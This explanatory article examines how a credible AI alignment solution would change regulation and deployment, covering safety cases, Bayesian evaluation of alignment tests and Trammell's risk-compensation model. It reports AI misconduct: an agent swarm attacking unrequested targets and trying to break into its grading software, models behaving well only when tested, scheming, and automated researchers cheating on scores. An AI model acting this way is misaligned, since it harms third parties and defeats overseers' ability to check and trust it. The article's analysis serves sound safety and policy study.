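# How a Credible Alignment Solution Would Change AI Regulation and Deployment

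## What a credible alignment solution is, and why its effects are disputed

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its developers or users intend, even when nobody is watching. Researchers have methods that keep present systems mostly on task, but as of December 2026, nobody has a method that the field accepts as sufficient for systems much more capable than people. If someone found one and convinced others that it worked, governments might relax their restrictions on AI, companies might release stronger systems sooner, or lawmakers might require everyone to use the method.

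The arguments made in 2026 for slowing AI make this a practical question. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours, leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode in favour of slowing down. If the reason to slow down is that safety work trails behind capability, a method that closed the gap would remove that reason. The restraint might still continue, because laws and other worries can remain after the original argument no longer applies.

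### What would count as a solution

A system that does what its operator wants is different from a system that has good values. If a landlord asks an AI agent to write letters that will frighten elderly tenants out of a rent-controlled building, an agent that faithfully serves its operator will write them, but one with good values will refuse. Alignment in the sense used here requires only faithful service, which leaves the tenants depending on the landlord's conscience. But if developers build in good values, somebody has to choose them, and a bad choice is hard to undo if the system acts on those values against the people trying to correct it. For this reason, some researchers aim at corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown. According to *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, developers must by a certain stage have fully solved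 either the core challenges of alignment or a related and almost equally difficult goal, such as corrigibility, that rules out a catastrophic loss of control.

The landlord's letters are a small case of misuse, which is harm people do with an AI system that follows their instructions. A large case would be a terrorist group using one to get a working recipe for a pathogen. Alignment with the user does nothing to prevent either, and a more obedient system may help the terrorists more.

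Solutions can also be full or partial. A full solution removes nearly all misalignment risk at every capability level in question, while a partial one lowers the risk at a given level but lets it rise again as systems become more capable. For example, having engineers read an agent's code for signs of sabotage may work when the agent writes a few hundred lines a day but fail when a successor writes more than any team can follow. The "Bumpers" plan on Anthropic's alignment blog is partial in this sense. It is meant for early AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work that people can) and rests on the hypothesis that if such a system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. That hypothesis may well be right about early systems without giving any assurance about later ones.

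A solution is credible when the parties whose decisions matter (developers, regulators, rival states, the public) have good reason to believe that it works. Governments and companies will act on what they believe about a solution, but the danger depends on whether it actually works. If a method works but nobody outside the laboratory can check it, a regulator has no grounds to lift restrictions. Regulators may also be convinced by a method that fails, and lift restrictions just when they are most needed.

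A solution may also carry an alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. For example, a second AI model that checks every action of a coding agent uses computing power and slows the agent down. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs," as quoted in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Companies would probably adopt a solution voluntarily if the tax were small, but a large tax would leave each company tempted to skip it, which is a reason to require it by law even after the technical problem is solved.

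Restraint means developing or deploying less, or later, than one would without safety concerns. A company that finishes a model in March and holds it until June for safety tests shows restraint. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made each risky act less dangerous, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely.

### Three predictions

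In his 2023 essay *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, argued that a solution would permit deployment that society would otherwise forbid. He was writing for readers who wanted to build quickly and thought safety slowed them down, and he argued that the lack of an alignment solution was the real obstacle. He shared some of their motives, fearing that if China reached AGI first, rapid growth in science and technology could give it a decisive advantage.

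Aschenbrenner asked whether society would allow anyone to deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and added in a footnote that widespread belief in such a chance would be enough. He thought people who picture AGI arriving in an otherwise unchanged world overlook how society would react. He compared this to the coronavirus pandemic, when hardly anyone in America seemed to be paying attention in February 2020 and the country was in lockdown a few weeks later. As AI became more powerful and alarming, he expected growing pressure from the press, employees, company boards and the national security establishment, and he predicted that much of this response would be clumsy. This supports his argument, because anything that can reassure the public is more valuable when the public is overcautious.

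Aschenbrenner argued that the alignment methods of the time relied on people to judge a model's behaviour, which people cannot do reliably when the system is far more capable than they are. His example was a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for its supervisors to understand. A developer that improvised might end up with a safe system but be unable to prove it was safe until very late. Asked whether the system would go haywire, the developer could answer only "probably not", and Aschenbrenner doubted that anyone would accept that. The argument holds even without fear of extinction, since a business could hardly use a model across the economy without assurance that it would obey the law. He concluded that alignment could well be the binding constraint on deployment, and that whoever wanted to win the race needed a solution clear enough to command a consensus. Even if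 public resistance blocked deployment in only half of the possible futures, the solution would be worth a great deal of money.

Three years later, voters and the heads of AI laboratories are alarmed, as Aschenbrenner forecast, but their alarm has done less to block deployment than he predicted. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Aschenbrenner had conceded that society's response might be wholly ineffectual. His prediction that an alignment solution would allow deployment therefore applies only where someone is actually blocking it.

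Others expect regulation to remain necessary after a solution, either because alignment leaves some dangers untouched or because any solution is likely to be partial. Amodei's list of AI risks includes loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption, and only loss of control is a failure of alignment. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, bases the case for restraint on the fact that safety work takes time. The arrangement he favours applies its checks afresh at each new level of capability, without assuming that anyone solves the problem "once and for all". He is more tentative about the dangers that alignment does not address. He guesses that counting them strengthens the case for restraint overall, but he thinks some forms of restraint could make the concentration of power worse.

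The remaining prediction is that bolder development would offset part of a solution's safety benefit. It comes from the study of accidents, where economists have formally modeled risk compensation. In an invented example, a developer plans ten releases of powerful models, each with an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 18%. A new method cuts the chance per release to 1%, which would lower the total to about 10%. But the developer, now more confident, makes fifteen releases, which raises the total to about 14% and cancels roughly half of the improvement. Twenty releases would bring the total back to about 18%.

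These predictions are compatible. In the same year, a solution could reassure a hesitant public, leave the rules on bioweapons in place and lead developers to deploy more than they otherwise would. Aschenbrenner and a believer in risk compensation both expect more deployment, but Aschenbrenner sees this as the benefit, while the believer in risk compensation sees it as a drawback to weigh against the gain in safety. Which of them is right depends on how much risk the extra deployment reintroduces.

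### Does safety progress replace restraint or support it?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, provides terms for this disagreement in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He names three "security factors" that determine whether a civilisation gets through the development of advanced AI. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

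Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together in a simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. To keep the frontier inside the range, a developer widens the range through safety progress, measures both through risk evaluation, and holds the frontier back when necessary through restraint. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where patches of toxic slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight to find it with (risk evaluation). They also need the discipline to stand still until the slime has melted (restraint).

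Whether an alignment solution removes the need for restraint depends on how far it extends. A full solution would make every capability level that developers intend to reach safe, so holding back would accomplish nothing and safety progress would replace restraint. If a solution made only the next level safe, developers would continue and soon face danger again, at a level they would not otherwise have reached. They would need as much restraint there as before, and perhaps more, since a run of safe advances gives them little practice in caution. Risk evaluation matters in both cases. A developer that overestimates the range of capabilities it can handle safely will exceed that range in good faith, so better alignment without better risk evaluation could make the outcome worse.

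Carlsmith says that safety progress widens the range and also makes a given level of capability cheaper to develop safely. People normally do more of something when it gets cheaper, and in his model this is harmless as long as the frontier stays inside the wider range. He calls reaching the benefits of superintelligent AI without losing control of it "victory", and avoiding the disaster by giving up some of the main benefits merely "costly non-failure". Faster development after a solution is therefore not by itself evidence of harmful risk compensation, which begins when developers advance further than the range has grown.

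Safety progress can also support restraint by giving a slowdown a possible end point. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once developers have shown suitable safety. He suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a regime with no serious plan for green-lighting. A regulator that has no way to approve further progress is asking for an indefinite ban, and a credible method for aligning systems would give it something to approve.

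Carlsmith's rough estimate of the value of delay supports the same conclusion. About 0.75% of living people die each year, and he puts the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, each year of delay prolongs them. He calculates that waiting is still worthwhile if each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two losses one counts. He thinks early safety research could easily achieve that for some years. After a full solution, almost no misalignment risk would remain, so by the same estimate another year of delay on alignment grounds would prolong the other risks with almost no safety benefit in return. Carlsmith accordingly warns advocates of restraint against demanding formal proof of safety before they lift it. Even a firm supporter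 of slowing down would therefore give a good enough solution considerable weight, one level at a time.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is the plainest public statement that developers should hold back because safety lags. He says that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities, so that prevention "has time to keep up". Pacing in his sense means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress.

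Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

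He proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work within each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei would spend the extra time on better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models worth studying, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before systems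 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disputes that timescale in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and asks for many years. The NDTV Profit article also describes a possible system of checkpoints, under which a model that reached a set level of capability could go no further until its developer produced evidence of specific safety properties, so producing that evidence would lift the restriction. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines principles for legislation and calls an outright pause undesirable, partly because he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

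Even so, solving alignment would not remove all of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. He also wants prevention to catch up with the risk of misuse, and he values slower progress partly because it gives the public time to deliberate about how society should use the technology. He concedes, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead the authoritarian states, above all China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued on the day the essay appeared that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal was just another attempt to capture the regulators.

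President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow regulation to stifle the technology (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). He opposed a slowdown while alignment was still unsolved, so federal pressure for restriction does not depend only on whether alignment is solved.

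## How anyone could tell that alignment had been solved

A rule that lifts restrictions once a developer has shown that its model is aligned needs to specify what evidence would show this. No single test would be enough, so a developer would have to combine several imperfect kinds of evidence, most of which become weaker as systems grow more capable.

### Kinds of evidence

The most common evidence comes from putting a model in a tempting situation and watching what it does. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, describes how this works there. One AI model acts as auditor, taking a scenario such as a shopping assistant on the dark web and trying to draw the target model into misbehaving. Another model then grades the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure available. It can show that a model misbehaves,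 or that it rarely does so in situations like the ones tried, but it reveals little about situations that nobody thought of. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Some models also recognise tests and may behave well only while the test lasts, which further weakens behavioural evidence. Like Aschenbrenner, Leike expects trouble once people can no longer understand what a model did.

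Researchers can also look inside a model for patterns that correspond to, for example, an intention to deceive. This might reveal a motive the model has never acted on, which a behavioural test cannot do. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, thinks it very unlikely that within about four years anyone will turn a whole advanced model into steps a person can follow. Simpler tools, such as a detector that reacts when a model lies, may arrive sooner. However, researchers have to test them on artificial examples of deception, and Greenblatt doubts that anyone can make these realistic enough. A detector that works on one model may also fail on a more capable successor.

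A theoretical guarantee could cover systems too capable to test, provided that its assumptions hold for them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument might look like. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a person judges the debate, and the training process rewards the winner. If honesty is the winning strategy, training should push both systems towards it. The developer then has to defend four claims:

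- Training has brought both systems close to their best play.
- At best play, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps that fraction from growing.
- The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

The sketch concerns a research agent that works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. A few mistakes in this setting mostly waste researchers' time. Given a perfect training objective, the developer could keep the agent's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, within a bound proportional to *ρk√T*, where *ρ* is the most harm one bad decision can do, *k* is the delay before retraining and *T* is the number of time steps. Running the agent four times as long only doubles the bound. But if one decision could release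 a pathogen, *ρ* is so large that the bound is useless.

The argument also assumes that the model does not avoid good strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not yet know how to guarantee this. They assume the system is not extremely superhuman, and they do not think anyone can make a strong alignment argument of this kind with current techniques.

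Outside audits add independence more than new evidence, because the auditors do not profit from a favourable answer. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Its six-person team has four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Readers of a redacted report must take part of it on trust, and even auditors with full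 access can use only the tests that exist.

A record of safe use can cover situations that testers never imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that earlier evaluations had missed but that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

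If a system completes *n* independent tasks without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that its disaster rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million clean tasks therefore put the rate below about one in a million, but only for that system doing tasks of that sort. The record is weak evidence of how the system would behave if given new powers, just as a bank clerk's record before getting the key to the vault is weak evidence of whether they would steal from it afterward.

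### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that experts give a new alignment method a 20% chance of working. They have a test that a working method passes 95% of the time and a failed method passes 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the method works if it passes:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 44%

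Of 100 such methods, 20 work, and 19 of those pass. But 24 of the 80 that do not work also pass, so most of the methods that pass do not work.

A second, independent test with the same error rates raises the chance that the method works to about 71%, and a third raises it to about 89%. Tests that share a weakness add much less. If the same team writes both tests from the same list of worries, a failed method that passes one will probably pass the other. Suppose a failed method that has passed the first test passes the second 80% of the time, while a working method still passes 95% of the time. Passing both tests then raises the chance that the method works to only about 48%. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues hope to combine independent arguments into a decent safety case even if each argument has flaws, which depends on the flaws being different. A reader's comment under Leike's essay raises the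 same problem for automated alignment research. Closely related AI models may make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human research groups catch errors partly because they work separately and criticise each other.

The error rates also come from systems that people could judge. If people can't judge a more capable system's work, failed methods may pass almost as often as sound ones. If both pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance that a method is sound at 20%.

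A regulator judging the evidence can make two errors: accepting a failed method or rejecting a sound one. Accepting a failed method endangers everyone the system can harm, including people in countries that had no part in the decision. If the result is permanent loss of control, nobody can correct the mistake. If the regulator rejects a sound method, the developer loses revenue and the public waits longer for medicines and other benefits, a loss that Carlsmith tries to count in estimating the value of delay. A less careful rival may also move ahead in the meantime.

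A regulator that sets a stricter standard will accept fewer failed methods but reject more sound ones. If wrongly accepting a method is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the regulator should demand at least 99% confidence. In the example, starting from 20% confidence, a method would have to pass six independent tests to reach that level. A failed method would pass all six less than one time in a thousand, but a sound method would fail at least one about a quarter of the time. Strictness still makes sense if developers can improve and resubmit a rejected method, as long as waiting is not very dangerous.

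Companies and regulators also have incentives to make different errors. A company collects the revenue from an early release but bears only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has reason to accept a claimed solution too readily. A regulator has reason to reject one too readily, because it gets blamed for a disaster but rarely for approving a medicine two years late.

### How a safety case works

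A safety case combines the evidence into one argument that others can challenge. The method was formally introduced in British nuclear regulation in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer might build one for an AI system. The developer first states which model the case covers, who can use it and with what safeguards. The developer then sets an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The claim that the system meets this objective is broken into smaller claims, each supported with evidence. The case is valid only while its assumptions hold, so a developer that had allowed for a year's improvement in the model would need a new case once the model improved beyond that.

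An independent reviewer then looks for gaps, and a board or regulator decides. They start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the developer has to argue that it is safe, and critics do not have to prove danger. The process depends heavily on the reviewer's competence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics in other industries have complained that safety cases give false assurance.

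A developer can argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Only the last argument rests on alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases but cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on confining its models and restricting what they can access. An accepted safety case therefore doesn't prove that anyone has solved alignment. A solution would matter most for systems that could cause a catastrophe and are too capable to confine.

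Safety engineers have criticised AI safety cases for starting too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with test flights as only one step. AI developers have tended to argue that a finished model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Greenblatt has similarly argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does this from the beginning.

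They also want developers to record the remaining risk and who accepted it. British practice requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means a company may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This is hard to judge when the remaining risk includes human extinction, since almost any effort might then seem worthwhile. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match. Some proposed laws would still require safety cases.

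### Greenblatt's case against expecting high assurance

Greenblatt argues that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks a person can do remotely. He defines a high-assurance case as an auditable argument that the risk of existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the lifetime of the company. If companies build such AI within four years, he puts their chance of making the case below 20%. He does not expect any company that fails to make the case to stop building such AI unless others stop too.

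The first obstacle Greenblatt sees to a high-assurance case is theft. A state that steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so such a case would very likely need security against the most capable states' highest-priority operations. He thinks no company is likely to achieve this within four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity.

The other main obstacle is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while pretending to be aligned. Even if the evidence from the model's design, experiments and behaviour were all favourable, he might still put the chance of scheming at about 3%, and he thinks there is only about a 15% chance of getting evidence that good. Lowering the chance of scheming to 0.25% would take further evidence that favours safety by 13 to 1. In the Bayes example, a pass favours a working method by only about 3 to 1. Safeguards that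 work even against a scheming model might help, but he thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't get a tenfold improvement from them at a cost it could bear.

Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add six years' worth of research, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need high-assurance cases of their own. He also expects that pausing long enough to complete the work would destroy a company's competitive position, unless its rivals had to pause too.

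Leike's argument is probably the strongest reply, although he does not address Greenblatt directly. He argues that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned enough to be trusted with it. Alignment researchers can understand such a model's work because it is in their own field. If people could eventually solve the problem, so could the model, and many copies might do it sooner.

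This only partly weakens Greenblatt's argument about time. His six-year estimate already includes help from AI, and Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge, which he says include alignment research. Even with a perfect alignment solution, theft would remain a problem, and so would company insiders using AI to seize power. An alignment breakthrough could therefore remove scheming as an obstacle and still leave a company without a high-assurance case.

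### Who would be convinced first

Developers would probably be convinced first, since they see the training data, the failed experiments and the model itself. They may also start out more hopeful. In the Bayes example, a developer who gives a method a 50% chance of working should move to 76% after one pass of the test, while a regulator who starts at 5% should move only to 14%, though both reason correctly from the same result. The regulator also needs staff who can check that result.

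A rival state has less access and more reason for suspicion. It may think the developer has arranged the evidence to get it to relax its precautions, and the details most likely to persuade it may also help it copy the system. Most of the public will never read a safety case and will judge by accidents and by whom they trust. A good advertising campaign might therefore convince them before specialists are convinced, or one frightening incident might keep them doubtful for years.

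These delays affect how a solution changes regulation and deployment. A company that believes in its method may press for deployment while its regulator is still checking the evidence. A rival state that is not convinced may keep racing. If the public becomes confident too early, politicians may lose their reason to support restrictions that specialists still consider necessary.

### Was alignment nearly solved in 2026?

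Some researchers had become much more optimistic about alignment by the start of 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. One reason for optimism is that language models learn a good deal about human values from human writing. Another is that capabilities have grown gradually enough for researchers to learn from mistakes.

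Leike's optimism comes from results at Anthropic. Audit scores improved considerably during 2025, and fairly simple changes to training almost eliminated one group of harmful behaviours in agents. He thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable but insists that "this doesn't mean it's solved". His colleague Evan Hubinger takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he calls most current models pretty well aligned. Both think the hard part is supervising systems that are smarter than people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who thinks safe AI is possible, is less reassuring about the companies. He told Transformer that they would need to make their systems millions of times safer and would not do so without regulation. Later in 2026, audits missed severe misalignment, which is also some reason to discount the improved scores.

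*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested how much of the remaining work AI could do. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass safety rules. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on several public benchmarks at once, without significantly reducing its general abilities or copying behaviour from a stronger model.

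The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. But only the agents could revise their work after seeing the results. Their score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a better score, and none of these became a reported method.

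In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the closest the study comes to a weaker system aligning its successor. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, so the result is weaker evidence than a pass on an independent test.

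People had chosen the ten failures and could measure each one, which made the task much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a superhuman system. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some dangerous failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability even with AI doing the research.

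## Models of a single decision-maker

Suppose an alignment method works, at least in part, and the developer knows how well. The developer's response depends partly on its rivals, but it is easier to begin with a developer that has none. Even without rivals, a rational and well-informed developer might respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk.

### Safety makes capability cheaper

Philip Trammell, an economist, has built a simple model of how this could happen. He applies to AI the idea of risk compensation, best known from Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety. In the model, a single developer decides how capable a system to deploy, and the system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. Let *C* stand for capability, which includes how widely the developer deploys the system, and let *S* stand for the safety work that others have already done. The chance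 of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. More capability lowers this chance and more safety work raises it. At C = 0 survival is certain, so zero represents the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe.

If the world survives, the developer gets a utility of C + k, utility being a number for how much someone values an outcome. Catastrophe has a utility of zero, so *k* measures how much better life without the risky system is than catastrophe. For most people *k* is positive. The developer chooses *C* to maximise its expected utility:

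e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Adding a little capability raises the prize by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers the chance of winning it by a proportion of 1/S. The developer should keep going until these are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The best capability is therefore

C = S − k

or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. Putting this choice back into the first formula gives the chance of survival:

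P = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−(1 − k/S))

As *S* grows, *k*/*S* shrinks, so if *k* is positive, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the developer chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of survival is about 61%. If *S* rises to 4, it chooses *C* = 3 and the chance falls to about 47%. If it had kept capability at *C* = 1, the chance would have risen to 78%. The developer is still better off by its own standards, because its expected utility rises from about 1.2 to 1.9.

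Trammell explains the result as a fall in the price of capability. The developer in effect buys capability with survival, and doubling *S* halves the price because the same chance of survival now allows twice the capability. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper may buy so many more that they spend more on carrots in total and have less money left for potatoes. Raising *C* from 1 to 2 would have kept survival at 61%. But the best choice requires C + k to double from 2 to 4, and since *k* stays at 1, *C* has to triple from 1 to 3.

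If *k* = 0, meaning the developer thinks life without the system is no better than catastrophe, survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. Safety work raises survival only if *k* is negative. A regulator would probably have a higher *k* than a company, and would therefore allow less capability. With *k* = 3 and *S* = 4, it would allow only *C* = 1, for a 78% chance of survival. But if *S* then doubled to 8, it would allow *C* = 5, and survival would fall to 54%. More cautious values therefore reduce the risk, but the regulator still responds to better safety by allowing more capability. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same kind of choice, similarly concludes that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Giving them better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

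Trammell uses an example from aviation to make the result more intuitive. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. He suggests something similar may have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable ones.

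The model also quantifies the difference between a solution that works and one that people only believe in. Starting again from S = 2 with k = 1, if a new method has no effect but the developer believes it has doubled S, the developer chooses C = 3 and the chance of survival drops from 61% to 22%. If the method does double S but the developer doesn't believe it, capability stays at 1 and survival rises to 78%. Trammell therefore suggests that, other things being equal, people who want to maximise survival should prefer safety work that developers underestimate. This advice is awkward for anyone who hopes a credible solution will persuade regulators to lift restrictions, because developers compensate for a solution they find credible by increasing capability.

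### A ceiling on capability

Trammell's strongest assumption is that the developer can always gain more by adding capability. In practice there is a limit to what anyone can build at a given time, and costs eventually exceed the benefits. He therefore adds a ceiling. Suppose that capability cannot go above 10. The developer still chooses S − k until it reaches the ceiling, at S = 11, and after that it has no way to take further advantage of safety work. With k = 1 the results are:

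| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 11 | 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% |

A partial solution that raises *S* from 2 to 11 makes catastrophe more likely, because it is just good enough to justify deploying the most capable system available. *S* has to reach 20 before the probability of survival returns to its level at *S* = 2. A full solution, at *S* = 100, raises that probability to about 90%. This is still below the 100% at *S* = 1, where the technology is so dangerous that the developer does not deploy it, but the developer gets the benefit of the system in return for the risk of about 10%.

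Aviation probably followed this path. Early safety improvements made flying common enough for many people to die in crashes, but pilots today would gain little by flying as recklessly as possible, so further improvements mostly save lives. Heroin is still on the other side of the curve. It causes fewer deaths than alcohol, partly because its dangers put people off. Trammell thinks that if it became as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and more would die.

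The ceiling is too sharp to be realistic. Trammell expects that a developer near the ceiling would still respond to better safety with at least a little more capability. The result also depends on where the ceiling is, which nobody knows for AI. If AI systems keep improving, the ceiling will keep rising, and a method that was once a full solution may become only a partial one.

A government could set a lower ceiling by law. If the law had held capability at 1 while *S* rose from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would have risen from 61% to 78%. Trammell mentions combining more safety work with a cap as one way around the problem. He also recommends work that makes moderately capable systems much safer without doing as much for the most capable ones, because a developer can't trade that kind of safety for more capability as easily.

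### Is anyone holding back?

One reader of Trammell's analysis objected that developers can compensate for a safety improvement by moving faster only if they were meaningfully holding back before. If they are already building as fast as they can, the improvement can't speed them up, so its whole benefit goes to safety. The reader doubted that developers were holding back much and thought they might never do so.

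This amounts to saying that developers are already at the ceiling. In the table, they would be at C = 10 whatever the value of *S*, and raising *S* from 2 to 4 would increase survival from about 1% to 8%. Trammell largely agreed about the present. He thought safety concerns were not holding developers far below what they would otherwise do, but that this had a good chance of changing. Once a system could bring enormous benefits if it worked and disaster if it did not, a developer would have a reason to wait, and a safety improvement would weaken that reason. He has no firm view on how large the effect would be in AI, and expects compensation usually to be only partial. One reason is that the risk is lower until developers respond to a safety improvement.

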